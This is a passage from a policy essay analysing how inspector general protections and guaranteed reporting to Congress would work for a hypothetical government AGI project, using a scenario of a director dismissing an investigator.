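| 30 | Congress has the report if the DNI obeyed the law, and perhaps nothing if the DNI didn't and the deputy kept quiet | Much the same, plus a lawsuit about the alleged breach | Congress has the original evidence and perhaps GAO's first results from the logs |

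Present law gives the IC IG a chance to act before the dismissal. If the inquiry focused on a senior intelligence official, the IC IG would have to report straight to the committees, possibly on day 1. But a careful investigator might want several days to find out who wrote the orders, and could be dismissed in the meantime.

A deputy who took over and couldn't settle a disagreement with the DNI would also have to notify the committees directly. If the president gave notice on day 3 of plans to name a different acting IC IG, the deputy could lawfully stay in charge until day 33. So under present law, a hostile DNI could keep the matter quiet only if the deputy went along or the president broke the law again.

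If the project were in the Energy Department instead, the acting IG would have to give Congress a list of open work by day 18. The entry for this inquiry might show only that the office had opened an administrative investigation into abuse of authority that quarter. A committee could ask for more, but it wouldn't know that the investigation involved secret orders to AI models.

Job protections have done little by day 30. The DNI has found a cause for dismissal, the court may not have ruled, and the project is still training models because the deputy's 60 days have not run out. Without the 60-day allowance, the project would have had to stop on day 3. Congress would have noticed, but might still not have known why the IC IG was dismissed.

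Guaranteed reporting gets the evidence to Congress by day 4, but the committees would have to be willing to use it. A 2025 Lawfare article argued that IGs' future independence depended less on legal protections than on whether Congress stood up for them. Executive Functions suggests that Steven Stebbins, the Pentagon's acting IG, was able to finish his report on Pete Hegseth's use of Signal partly because senators from both parties had asked for it. The leaders of the intelligence committees could give the project's IG similar support by jointly requesting regular reports before any scandal.

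### Could a protected inspector general leak, obstruct or go unchecked?

Each additional inspector adds to the risk of leaks, because a foreign spy could recruit them, and the sealed file would be worth stealing. The file should therefore contain findings and references to logs but no model weights, and inspectors should examine the models inside the project's data centers. IGs can also be careless, as Steve Linick was with his personal email account. For-cause protection would still let the government dismiss or prosecute an IG who leaked secrets.

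An IG could obstruct the project by wasting engineers' time, but can't order it to stop. In a real emergency, the DNI could still block an inquiry. Congress should probably keep that power, which also helps show that the IG is an inferior officer. Obstruction is a much stronger objection to the spending condition, because an IG could halt the whole project by resigning if the deputy did not count as a qualified IG.

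Strong protection from dismissal could leave a bad IG whom nobody can remove, but an IG who deserves dismissal can still have something important to tell Congress. In 2024 a panel of fellow IGs found that the Homeland Security IG, Joseph Cuffari, had abused his authority and engaged in substantial misconduct, according to the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *Trump Administration's Undercutting of Oversight Hurts Taxpayers and Beneficiaries*. The panel recommended that the president consider removing him, which even for-cause protection would have allowed. He kept his job, and in March 2026 he told Congress that his department was obstructing him.

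An AGI project would need a peer panel with a firm deadline and members who already had the necessary clearances, because the IGs' existing committee has taken years over some cases. The problem would be less serious if reporting were guaranteed, since the president could dismiss a bad IG immediately and the congressional committees would still get the IG's open findings and decide for themselves whether to believe them.
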